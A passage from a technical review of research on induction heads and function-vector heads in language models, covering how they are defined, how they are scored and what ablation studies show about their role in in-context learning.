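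Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead counted every head scoring above 0.8 as an induction head. In their standard model with a billion parameters, 12 of 128 heads passed that threshold at some point in training, while a top-3% rule would have kept only four. A fixed-percentage rule also labels some heads as induction heads in every model, even a one-layer model that has none.

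### Three hard cases

Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose a literal definition, then looked for heads that satisfy it and also do something more abstract. They present three such heads from their 13-billion-parameter model.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copying head repeats names and phrases from the Harry Potter passage, as expected. It has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three heads, so a high score doesn't mean that a head only does literal matching.

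The translation head works on a sentence given in English, then French, then German. At each word, it attends to the word in an earlier version that comes next in meaning. Its attention jumps back and forth a little because the languages differ in word order and in the number of tokens per word. It doesn't always directly raise the probability of the correct translation, but on balance it helps. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further, since the head is in layer 7 of 40.

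Whether this head counts as an induction head depends on how much copying the definition requires. A head that raised all 25 tokens in the test about equally would score close to −1, so this head's score of 0.20 still shows a clear tendency to copy. But a researcher who required a score of 0.5 would exclude it. The score also counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head that copies weakly can get the same score as one whose output later layers turn into a word.

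Olsson and colleagues tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". Each line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit, and the number indicates which of the four combinations it is. At the colon, the head should attend to the number on an earlier line with the same combination. It puts about 65% of its attention on correct positions, compared with roughly 25% if it attended evenly to the earlier numbers. It often skips lines that share a word with the current one but have a different combination.

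The pattern-matching head departs from literal induction only in what it matches, because the number it copies is already in the prompt. The translation head also departs from it in what it outputs, since it helps predict a word that may not have appeared yet. Only a head that departs in its output could produce the answer to an abstractive task.

All three are hand-picked examples. Without ablations, they show what such heads can do but not how much the model relies on them.

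### Semantic induction heads

Later researchers extended the name to heads they found with other tests. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and raise the probability of a related one. For example, a head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "writing" because the text is about a pen used for writing.

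Their test starts with pairs of related words in a text. Whenever a head attends mainly to the first word of a pair, they calculate the probability $p_k$ that the head's output alone would give to each earlier token $k$. They subtract the average $\bar{p}$, set negative results to zero, and compute the related word's share of what remains:

$$a = \frac{q_{\text{related}}}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p}).$$

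Suppose there are six earlier tokens, and the head's output gives 8% to "writing", 4% to "pen" and nothing to the others. Subtracting the average of 2% leaves 6 points for "writing" and 2 for "pen", so the index is 6/8, or 0.75.

In InternLM2-1.8B, the best heads had an index of about 0.3 for the relations between a verb and its subject or object. When Ren and colleagues replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the index stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found that 5 to 15 heads represented each one.

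These heads need not have either of the properties that define an induction head. The test doesn't check whether the current token has occurred before, and a head scores well by raising the probability of a word other than the one it attends to. These heads resemble induction heads only in that they use one earlier word to make another earlier word more likely.

The link to in-context learning is also weak. Ren and colleagues trained a 20-layer model and found that the index of some heads began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, around the time that the model began to give correct answers on few-shot classification. They infer that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. But the index of other heads rose from the start of training, and they chose which heads to plot because the index of those heads increased. They didn't test their inference by removing heads.

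### Copying words instead of tokens

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for a second kind of induction head. It starts from a problem with translation by token-level copying. "Potatoes" and its French translation, "pommes de terre", don't divide into the same number of tokens, so a head that copies one token at a time has no natural way to translate one into the other.

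Feucht and colleagues proposed that language models copy text by two routes, an idea they borrowed from the psychology of reading. People can read a word by turning its letters into sounds or by recognising it as a whole. Some patients with brain injuries have lost the first route, and one of them read "canary" aloud as "parrot". In their account of language models, token induction heads copy one token after another, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

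To find concept heads, they used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The procedure has three steps:

1. The first prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again followed by "w". The model should continue with "ax".
2. The second prompt is the same except that other random tokens replace the first half, so "waxwing" no longer appears.
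3. The researchers take one head's output from the first prompt, at the token just before the final "w", and insert it at the same place in the second prompt. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase in the probability of "ax".

At the position where the output is taken, the next token is "w" and the one after that is "ax". A head that promotes "ax" at that position has probably carried more of the word than its first token. The token-copying score uses random tokens instead of words and measures the probability of the next token.

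They tested four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Few heads ranked near the top on both scores, and the scores were uncorrelated. The attention patterns also differed. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", token heads attended to the word's first token, while concept heads attended to its last token, where models tend to store a word's meaning.

They then removed the top heads of each kind by mean ablation. Each prompt listed ten words and then, in the same order, their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

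| Heads removed | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translations, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Concept heads | Unaffected | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and reordering the rest. Llama-3-8B replaced a Python loop with a one-line expression of the same idea.

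A further experiment supports the view that concept heads carry meaning. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads, which represent the task, changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. However, the two groups are not fully separate, since in both Llama models the same head had the highest score for concept copying and for function vectors.

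The ablations are good evidence that these models can translate without their strongest token-copying heads. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with meaning. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy on word lists rather than the token-loss difference, so their results don't show how much either kind of head contributes on ordinary text.

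### Induction over abstract roles

Symbolic induction heads are even more abstract. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* examined how Llama3-70B completes ABA or ABB patterns of arbitrary tokens. For example, after "plum grey plum" and "seven lamp seven", the model should continue "over chair" with "over". The model was right 95% of the time after two examples.

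In the proposed mechanism, early heads label each token by its role in the pattern, A or B. Symbolic induction heads then predict the next role, and later heads look up the token with that role. The study's deliberately broad definition of "induction" covers any prediction based on which items have followed which in the prompt, whether the items are tokens or roles.

To find the middle stage, the researchers compared two prompts whose correct answer is "over". One follows the pattern ABA and ends in "over chair", and the other follows ABB and ends in "chair over". They took a head's output at the end of the ABB prompt and inserted it into the ABA prompt. If the output represents the token "over", the answer should stay the same. If it represents the role B, the model should switch to "chair", the B in the ABA prompt. A small set of heads in the middle layers caused the switch to "chair".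 Removing the top-ranked ones quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas removing other heads from the same layers had no such effect until almost all were gone.

Symbolic induction heads are distinct from ordinary induction heads and seem to be largely the same heads as function-vector heads. Across all heads in the model, the correlation between this effect and the prefix-matching score was only 0.13, compared with 0.82 for the function-vector score.

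A model can also complete such patterns without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the same kind of task. The models developed the early heads that label roles, but applied the rule differently. They stored the last two tokens in separate parts of the final position's vector, and later layers rotated that vector, depending on the rule, to move the correct token to where the model reads its answer. Success at abstract pattern completion is therefore not evidence of an induction head, even broadly defined, unless researchers also test the heads themselves.

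### How the definition changes the causal claim

Under the strict definition, researchers can use ablation to test whether induction heads drive in-context learning, and the answer may be no for many tasks. Llama-2-7B still produced translations and antonyms without its top token-copying heads. In Llama3-70B, most of the heads that complete ABA patterns do not have high prefix-matching scores.

The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning has almost no content under the widest definition of "induction head". Olsson and colleagues describe the more loosely defined heads as matching items that are similar "in some space", without specifying which space. But every attention head retrieves by similarity in the space of its own queries and keys, and all in-context learning depends on attention. If any head that retrieves by similarity counts as an induction head, the claim holds for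 every transformer.

The term's use has broadened. Akyürek and colleagues' n-gram heads are still close to the original definition, since they match identical tokens. But a review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), also classes "deduction heads" as a specialised variant of induction heads. These help a model navigate a tree by moving information up one level at a time over several layers.

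Olsson and colleagues' claim lies between the two extremes. They identify induction heads by the literal test, then propose that the same heads also perform the abstract tasks. Their claim predicts that removing heads that pass the literal test will impair performance on abstract tasks. The dual-route ablations count against this prediction for translation.

But that verdict depends on how researchers rank the heads. Feucht and colleagues ranked them by their effect on the probability of the next token. In Llama-2-7B, this score had a correlation of 0.63 with a version of the prefix-matching score, so the two share only about 40% of their variation. A head like the 2022 translation head would rank near the top for prefix matching but could rank much lower for copying. Removing the top prefix-matching heads might therefore damage translation, even though removing the top token-copying heads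 did not.

### One head, two kinds of matching

Defenders of the broader hypothesis can reply that literal and abstract matching need not belong to different heads. Olsson and colleagues emphasise that their translation and pattern-matching heads are the very same heads that pass the test on random tokens. They suggest two possible reasons:

- The head runs one general procedure, and literal copying is a special case of it, just as repeating an English sentence is a special case of translating it.
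- The head copies literally when it works directly on the tokens, and behaves more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, which may give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors.

Some findings in the dual-route study support this reply. One head in Llama-2-7B had the third-highest token-copying score but also attended to the ends of words, and a strong concept-copying head also attended somewhat to the next token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so one kind may develop from the other, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia. These cases are exceptions, since the top heads of the two kinds had little overlap.

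Even if one head produces both behaviors, it may do so by separate mechanisms. Each head in the 13-billion-parameter model works with vectors of 128 dimensions, which could hold more than one kind of match. Removing the whole head can't show whether the mechanisms are separate, because it would stop both behaviors either way. A better experiment would damage one of the head's inputs and check whether the two behaviors fail together.

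In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) did an experiment of this kind on a simpler ability. They built sequences in which the same token has different successors in different contexts, as "San" does in a text about both San Antonio and San Francisco. All the induction heads they studied had passed a literal matching test. On the new sequences, some attended to every earlier successor about equally, while others, in later layers, learned to attend more to the successor from the right context. When they zero-ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller of their three main models performed at chance, and the largest did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

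They then removed one earlier head in Qwen2.5-1.5B and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one from the right context. The head therefore relied on at least partly different inputs for literal matching and for choosing the context. This fits the second explanation better than the first. However, this result covers only one pair of heads, and the context in these sequences consists of identical tokens rather than words with similar meanings.

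The equivalent experiment on a translation head would disrupt whatever gives English and French words similar vectors. If the head then stopped translating but still copied random tokens, it would have two mechanisms that share some parts. If both abilities declined equally, and general damage to the model could not explain the decline, a single mechanism would be the better explanation.

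## Removing induction heads from large pretrained models

Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from models with at most six layers. Later researchers removed heads from pretrained models with up to 20 billion parameters, and several found large drops in few-shot accuracy. The size of the drop depends heavily on the task, and most of all on whether the model learned the labels' meanings during pretraining.

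### Pruning a model with 66 billion parameters

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* first looked for unnecessary heads in OPT-66B, a large open model from Meta, and then checked whether the important heads were induction heads.

OPT-66B has 4,608 heads, too many to remove one by one on each of 14 tasks. The researchers therefore estimated the importance of each head from a gradient:

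$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\left| z_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_h} \right|.$$

Here $z_h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output went to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly with the output.

They then removed heads in steps of 10%, least important first. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone, whether the prompt contained no examples, one or five. Removing MLPs lowered accuracy much sooner. Accuracy without examples held up until about 20% of the MLPs were gone, but accuracy with examples began to fall sharply after 10%.

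To measure the overlap with induction heads, the researchers added up the prefix-matching scores of the heads that remained after each step. The total fell slowly until 40% of the heads had been removed, then steeply. If importance were unrelated to induction, the total would have fallen by about 40% by that point, so the least important heads do little prefix matching. The heads that mattered most when the prompt included examples also had somewhat higher prefix-matching scores than those that mattered most without examples.

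This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, mainly because the researchers never removed the induction heads as a group. The model also kept its accuracy between the 40% and 70% marks while quickly losing prefix-matching capacity, so it can evidently spare some of that capacity. Finally, the importance ranking has little to do with examples in particular. Rankings made with one example and with five had an average correlation of 0.41, only slightly higher than the 0.37 to 0.39 between rankings made with and without examples.

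### Removing the top heads from two models

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They selected the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (23 or 69 heads in InternLM2) and mean-ablated them, using averages over 500 long samples of written and spoken English. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

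Their first tasks use the labels "Foo" and "Bar", so the model has to learn from the examples what the labels mean. In three tasks, it must distinguish strings of letters with a certain pattern from random strings. In the others, it must classify pairs of words, for instance by separating a fruit and an animal ("grape shark") from a piece of furniture and a profession ("couch soldier"). Without examples, the intact models do no better than chance. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent, with ten examples in the prompt (20 for the last row).

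| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition ("J E J E") | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion ("V H H H") | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding ("N F I F N") | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs, two kinds | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four kinds | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

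On the repetition task, removing about ten induction heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, lowers accuracy by 31.6 points, while removing random heads lowers it by 5.4. InternLM2's accuracy on the same task falls less, from 88.1% to 73.4%, when the top 1% of heads are removed. Removing the top 3% lowers it only slightly further, to 72.5%.

The choice of ablation method matters little here. With zero ablation, Llama's accuracy on the repetition task falls to 59.5%, almost the same as with mean ablation. Zero-ablating random heads lowers accuracy by only one point, but for that test Crosbie and Shutova drew the random heads from nearly all layers, which makes the comparison less strict.

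The word pairs are the better test of looser matching. Crosbie and Shutova set up the two-way version so that an example such as "mango monkey" never appears when the query is "mango shark", which forces the model to match by category. Removing 1% of heads lowers the score by only about three points with ten examples, but by 11 points with five. Removing 3% lowers it by 30 points even with ten examples. Category matching therefore seems to rely on more heads than the letter tasks do, or to have more backups.

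To label "J E J E" correctly in the letter tasks, a model must notice that the string repeats, and literal induction heads are good at detecting repeats. Removing induction heads could therefore have damaged the model's ability to see the pattern, its ability to learn the label from the examples, or both.

### Language tasks with familiar labels

Crosbie and Shutova then tested ordinary classification tasks with meaningful labels, mostly "Yes" and "No". They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none, and reported the percentage of this benefit that each ablation removed. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews, removing the top 1% eliminated 113% of the benefit.

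The second figure reflects a small drop in accuracy. The examples added only 2.2 points on SST-2 before the ablation, which lowered ten-example accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5%. Accuracies are easier to interpret, so each cell below gives Llama's accuracy without examples and then with ten.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (SUBJ) | 52.6 → 74.7 | 52.7 → 60.7 | 53.7 → 73.2 |
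| Word sense (WIC) | 51.4 → 61.6 | 51.3 → 57.1 | 52.0 → 59.3 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 71.1 → 79.4 | 67.2 → 72.6 | 69.0 → 77.3 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 92.4 → 94.6 | 92.8 → 92.5 | 92.2 → 94.6 |
| Questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 77.8 → 79.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 | 71.9 → 77.1 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 70.0 → 80.2 | 69.2 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 77.7 |

On the subjectivity task, the ablation leaves zero-shot accuracy unchanged but removes most of the improvement from adding examples. This is the clearest result in the table, and InternLM2 shows a similar but smaller effect. The abstract overstates the effect on several tasks when it describes few-shot performance after the ablation as close to zero-shot performance. On word sense and entailment, the examples still add more than half of what they added before the ablation.

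One weakness of this measure is that the benefit of examples can grow even when accuracy falls. On BoolQ, removing random heads raised the benefit from 1.8 to 5.2 points because it reduced accuracy without examples more than accuracy with them.

ETHOS is the real exception, because removing induction heads did not reduce the benefit of examples, and removing random heads did more harm. On this task, at least with familiar labels, the top prefix-matching heads don't seem to matter.

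### Labels without meaning

The damage grew when Crosbie and Shutova replaced the labels in the same tasks with "Foo" and "Bar". The table leaves out Llama's results on entailment and BoolQ, where the intact model was at or near chance. All prompts contain ten examples.

| Task with "Foo" and "Bar" | Llama: intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | InternLM2: intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
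|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 94.0 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Subjectivity | 69.8 | 49.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 51.3 | 62.6 |
| Hate speech | 70.3 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 76.7 |
| Entailment | – | – | – | 80.1 | 61.7 | 77.7 |
| BoolQ | – | – | – | 80.7 | 70.1 | 79.5 |

Removing the same ten heads from Llama lowers its sentiment score by 2.1 points when the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", and by 23.3 points when they are "Foo" and "Bar". Hate speech, the exception above, also shows a large effect with the "Foo" and "Bar" labels. The ablation does more harm when Llama must learn what the labels mean than when it can recognise the task from them, which fits the distinction Pan and colleagues drew between learning a task and recognising one.

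InternLM2 is an exception on sentiment classification. With meaningless labels, it is as accurate as Llama, but it loses less than one point of accuracy without the top 1% of its heads by prefix matching and less than two points without the top 3% (69 heads). At least one large model can therefore use arbitrary labels on at least one task without its strongest prefix-matching heads.

### Blocking one attention pattern

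Removing a head stops everything it does, including functions unrelated to induction. Crosbie and Shutova addressed this with attention knockout, which keeps the head but blocks its attention to certain positions. In the chosen heads, they blocked each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category. For example, a colon could not attend to the labels that followed earlier colons, and a fruit could not attend to the words that followed earlier fruits.

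Technically, they set the raw attention score of each blocked position to minus infinity before the softmax. If a head had given a share $b$ of its attention to the blocked positions, the new weights are

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is blocked,} \\[2pt] \dfrac{A_{ij}}{1-b} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If blocking a head's attention to certain positions lowers accuracy as much as removing the head, the head must contribute to the task mainly by attending to those positions. In Llama, blocking the attention pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task from 91.3% to 65.3%, while removing the heads lowered it to 59.7%.

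In the letter tasks, the block covered only what followed labels, line breaks and colons. Letters could still attend to one another, so the heads could still help the model detect that "J E J E" repeats. Accuracy fell by 26 points anyway, so most of the damage probably comes from the lost connection between the query and the earlier labels.

The two models differ when the top 3% of heads are blocked or removed. In Llama, blocking the pattern does less damage than removing the heads, especially on the two-way word pairs (82.2% against 69.4%), so those heads contribute something beyond the pattern. In InternLM2, blocking does more damage, with accuracy on the repetition task falling to 61.2%, against 72.5% when the heads are removed. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on their pattern, but the formula suggests a simpler reason. Once the pattern is blocked, a head that gave 90%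 of its attention to labels gives ten times as much as before to everything else and writes the result into the residual stream, which can do more harm than removing the head.

Knockout is more specific than removal, but it still disables more than induction. A head that can't attend from a colon to earlier labels can't copy those labels or use them in any other way. Crosbie and Shutova also don't report blocking the same positions in random heads, and they tested knockout only on the letter and word tasks.

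### A shift towards one answer

An average accuracy near 50% can mean that a model is guessing or that it gives the same answer every time. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) distinguished the two by rebuilding the binary tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scoring items with the pattern separately from those without it.

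With ten examples and the top 3% of heads removed, the model's accuracy on patterned items fell by 75 to 77 points on the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points on the word pairs. On items without the pattern, accuracy rose in all five tasks, by 3 to 38 points. A fall of 77 points leaves accuracy at 23% at most, far below chance. The damaged model mostly stops giving the label for "pattern". Some of its answers were neither label. Crosbie and Shutova avoided that problem by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels, but their averages would hide a shift from one label to the other.

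The asymmetry may mean that the ablated model learned the labels correctly but can no longer detect patterns. Every input would then appear to have no pattern, making "Bar" the right label. The knockout results make this explanation less likely for the letter tasks.

Doan and colleagues also silenced 250 MLP neurons in the last fifth of the layers, chosen because they become more active when a text starts to repeat itself. With ten examples, this alone lowered the score on patterned items by 38 to 68 points. Silencing the neurons and removing the heads together lowered it by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer a cascade in which induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons. But in a strict cascade, disabling both would do no more damage than disabling either one. The extra damage suggests that the heads and the neurons contribute at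 least partly by separate routes.

### Repeated sequences and speech

Other studies removed induction heads from models and had them continue or reproduce a sequence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest task. The prompt shows lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a final list for the model to copy. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing induction heads impaired this copying more than removing random heads did.

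This result is expected from the definition of an induction head, since the task is literal copying. However, it's not entirely clear which heads Bajaj and colleagues removed. They report an average induction score of about 0.3 across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads reach 0.3 in the closely related Llama-3-8B. The two groups probably measured slightly different things.

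Saanum and colleagues used a harder kind of repetition for the experiment on Qwen2.5 described in the previous section. They arranged a small set of tokens into chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and strung the chunks together in random order. The token "c" is followed by "a" in the second chunk and by "b" in the third, so a model must work out which chunk it is in. In another version, the chunks form larger chunks, again in random order.

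Removing all induction heads reduced accuracy severely or to chance on both versions. The intact models do more than copy, because they choose the right successor. But every predictable token in these sequences has already followed the current token earlier in the sequence. Without heads that find these earlier successors, the model has no candidates to choose from, whichever component makes the choice. Saanum and colleagues also studied the same heads on sentences about San Antonio and San Francisco, but for those sentences they examined only where the heads attend.

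*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tests SpiritLM on reading sentences aloud. SpiritLM is a version of Llama-2-7B further trained on speech, which it represents as tokens of 25 milliseconds each. A prompt gives example sentences as text and then as speech, and ends with a new sentence in text only. A separate speech recogniser transcribes the model's output for scoring. In the basic condition, a single example helps even though it shares no words with the new sentence.

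Pouw and colleagues scored heads for prefix matching on the prompts themselves, separately for speech and text, and zeroed the top 50 heads on each list. Both ablations caused a large drop in performance. Zeroing the 25 heads found only on the speech list caused a similar drop, and zeroing the 25 found only on the text list caused a smaller one. Zeroing random heads had little effect. Zeroing the heads that attended most to unrelated earlier tokens slightly improved performance, which shows that not all heads that attend strongly to earlier tokens are useful.

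According to the abstract, the ablation "completely removes" the ability, but the results section has the safer description, a substantial drop. Another possible explanation for the finding is that speech at this resolution is full of repeated tokens, and the model may need heads that track them to produce intelligible speech at all. Ruling this out would require knowing how the same ablation affects the model when the prompt contains no examples.

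### Single heads and MLPs in small models

Effects are much less consistent when researchers remove only one head. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the top induction head in eight small open models and measured the damage to copying on artificial sequences. For comparison, he removed the whole MLP in the same layer. In the table, higher numbers mean more damage, and negative numbers mean copying improved.

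| Model | Top induction head removed | MLP in the same layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 |

The MLP mattered more than the head in five of the eight models. The head mattered more in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. These were also the only models in which removing the head did significantly more damage than removing one of 24 random heads. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction circuits play a causal role, not that attention matters more than MLPs.

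The comparison is uneven because an MLP is a far larger part of a model than one head, and removing it disturbs everything downstream. The small effects of removing the head are more informative. The intact models' copying scores are between about 11 and 18 in magnitude, so even the largest effect is only about 12% of the intact score. All eight models have a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87, yet most of them copy almost as well without it.

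Redundancy probably explains why removing one head has a small effect, as in the toy models of Singh and colleagues. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) sorted heads into communities by how well the output of one lines up with the input of another, as read from the weights. Removing one community, which contained all five of a model's induction heads along with other heads, destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying. Some of this loss may come from the other heads, but the result fits the view that a small effect from removing one head is weak evidence about induction as a whole.

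### What the tasks and controls leave open

The large effects come mostly from tasks that suit induction heads, in which the model must reproduce a sequence, continue a repeated one, or choose between arbitrary labels that appear in the prompt. The effects are smaller and less regular when the labels are familiar. The studies include almost no abstractive tasks, whose answers the model can't copy, though reading aloud is a partial exception. None of the studies reports how removing induction heads changes a large model's token-loss difference on ordinary text, which is what Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis is about.

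Random heads are also a weak control. If OPT-66B is typical, a large model can lose most of its heads with little effect on these tasks, so most heads in a random set will hardly matter. Removing almost any set of heads chosen for doing something useful would do more damage. Choosing the random heads from the same layers, as Crosbie and Shutova did, only partly solves this problem.

The ablation experiments don't control for other functions of the same heads. A head with a high prefix-matching score may also have another function, such as acting as a function-vector head. Removing a head with both functions stops both, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy which one the task needed. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge a related limit, that experiments like theirs can't establish whether induction heads are the only mechanism. A more demanding test would compare induction heads with heads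 that matter just as much for few-shot tasks but have low prefix-matching scores.

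## Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt separately removed induction heads and function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples show. Earlier ablation studies had not made this comparison. Across 12 models, few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, while induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference in all but the smallest models.

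### A vector that carries a task

In 2023, two groups found that inserting a single vector can make a model perform a task without examples in its prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, many few-shot prompts for antonyms. They averaged the model's internal vectors in layer 12 at the last token of each prompt, then added this average at the same layer while the model read a new word without examples. The model produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time.

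A vector built from a few attention heads works much better. Todd and colleagues picked the 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads that contributed most to few-shot tasks. They averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, then added the ten averages to get what they call a function vector. The table shows its effect on average accuracy across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation, counting only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

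| Model | No examples | With function vector | Examples with shuffled answers | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. The vector has a large effect in early and middle layers but little in the last third of the model. A vector that simply contained the answer should work in late layers too, so this one seems to trigger a procedure that later layers carry out.

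Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the model's whole internal vector at the final arrow of a few-shot prompt. The prompt ended with a dummy question so that the vector could not contain the answer to the real one. They then inserted the vector while the model read only the real question. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while the model reached only 10–20% accuracy without the vector. They also gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples were of picking the last item in a list and the vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time.

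Function vectors could explain success on abstractive tasks. In the earlier "goodbye →" prompt, for example, a vector for translation into French could trigger "au revoir". How models build such vectors is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

### Scoring a head on shuffled examples

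To find the heads that carry a task, Todd and colleagues tested how well each head could repair a prompt with useless examples. For a task $t$, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on proper few-shot prompts and average the head's output at the last token. Call the average $\bar{a}^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in each prompt, so that the pairs no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replace the head's output at the last token with $\bar{a}^t$, and record how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.

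The function-vector score is the average rise over prompts and tasks:

$$S_{FV} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a := \bar{a}^t\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a shuffled prompt is "hot → short, tall → empty, full → cold, big →" and the model gives "small" a probability of 10%. If replacing one head's output raises this to 15%, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. An average score of 0.05 would be high, since the best head in GPT-J averages about 0.053 and the best in Llama 2 7B about 0.047.

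The average $\bar{a}^t$ comes from prompts with many different questions, so it mostly contains what prompts for the same task have in common and little about any particular answer.

Function-vector heads look like induction heads on few-shot prompts because they attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Many of them don't show this pattern on repeated random tokens. Three of GPT-J's top ten function-vector heads had fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). Todd and colleagues concluded that induction heads play a role in forming function vectors, but that other heads also contribute.

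### Two rankings of the same heads

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models on both prefix matching and function vectors. The models are seven from the Pythia family, four from the GPT-2 family, and Llama 2 7B. They range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters and have between 48 and 1,200 heads. Yin and Steinhardt computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured the damage from ablation on 19 others, to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same tasks.

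In seven models, the top 2% of heads on the induction ranking and the top 2% on the function-vector ranking had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

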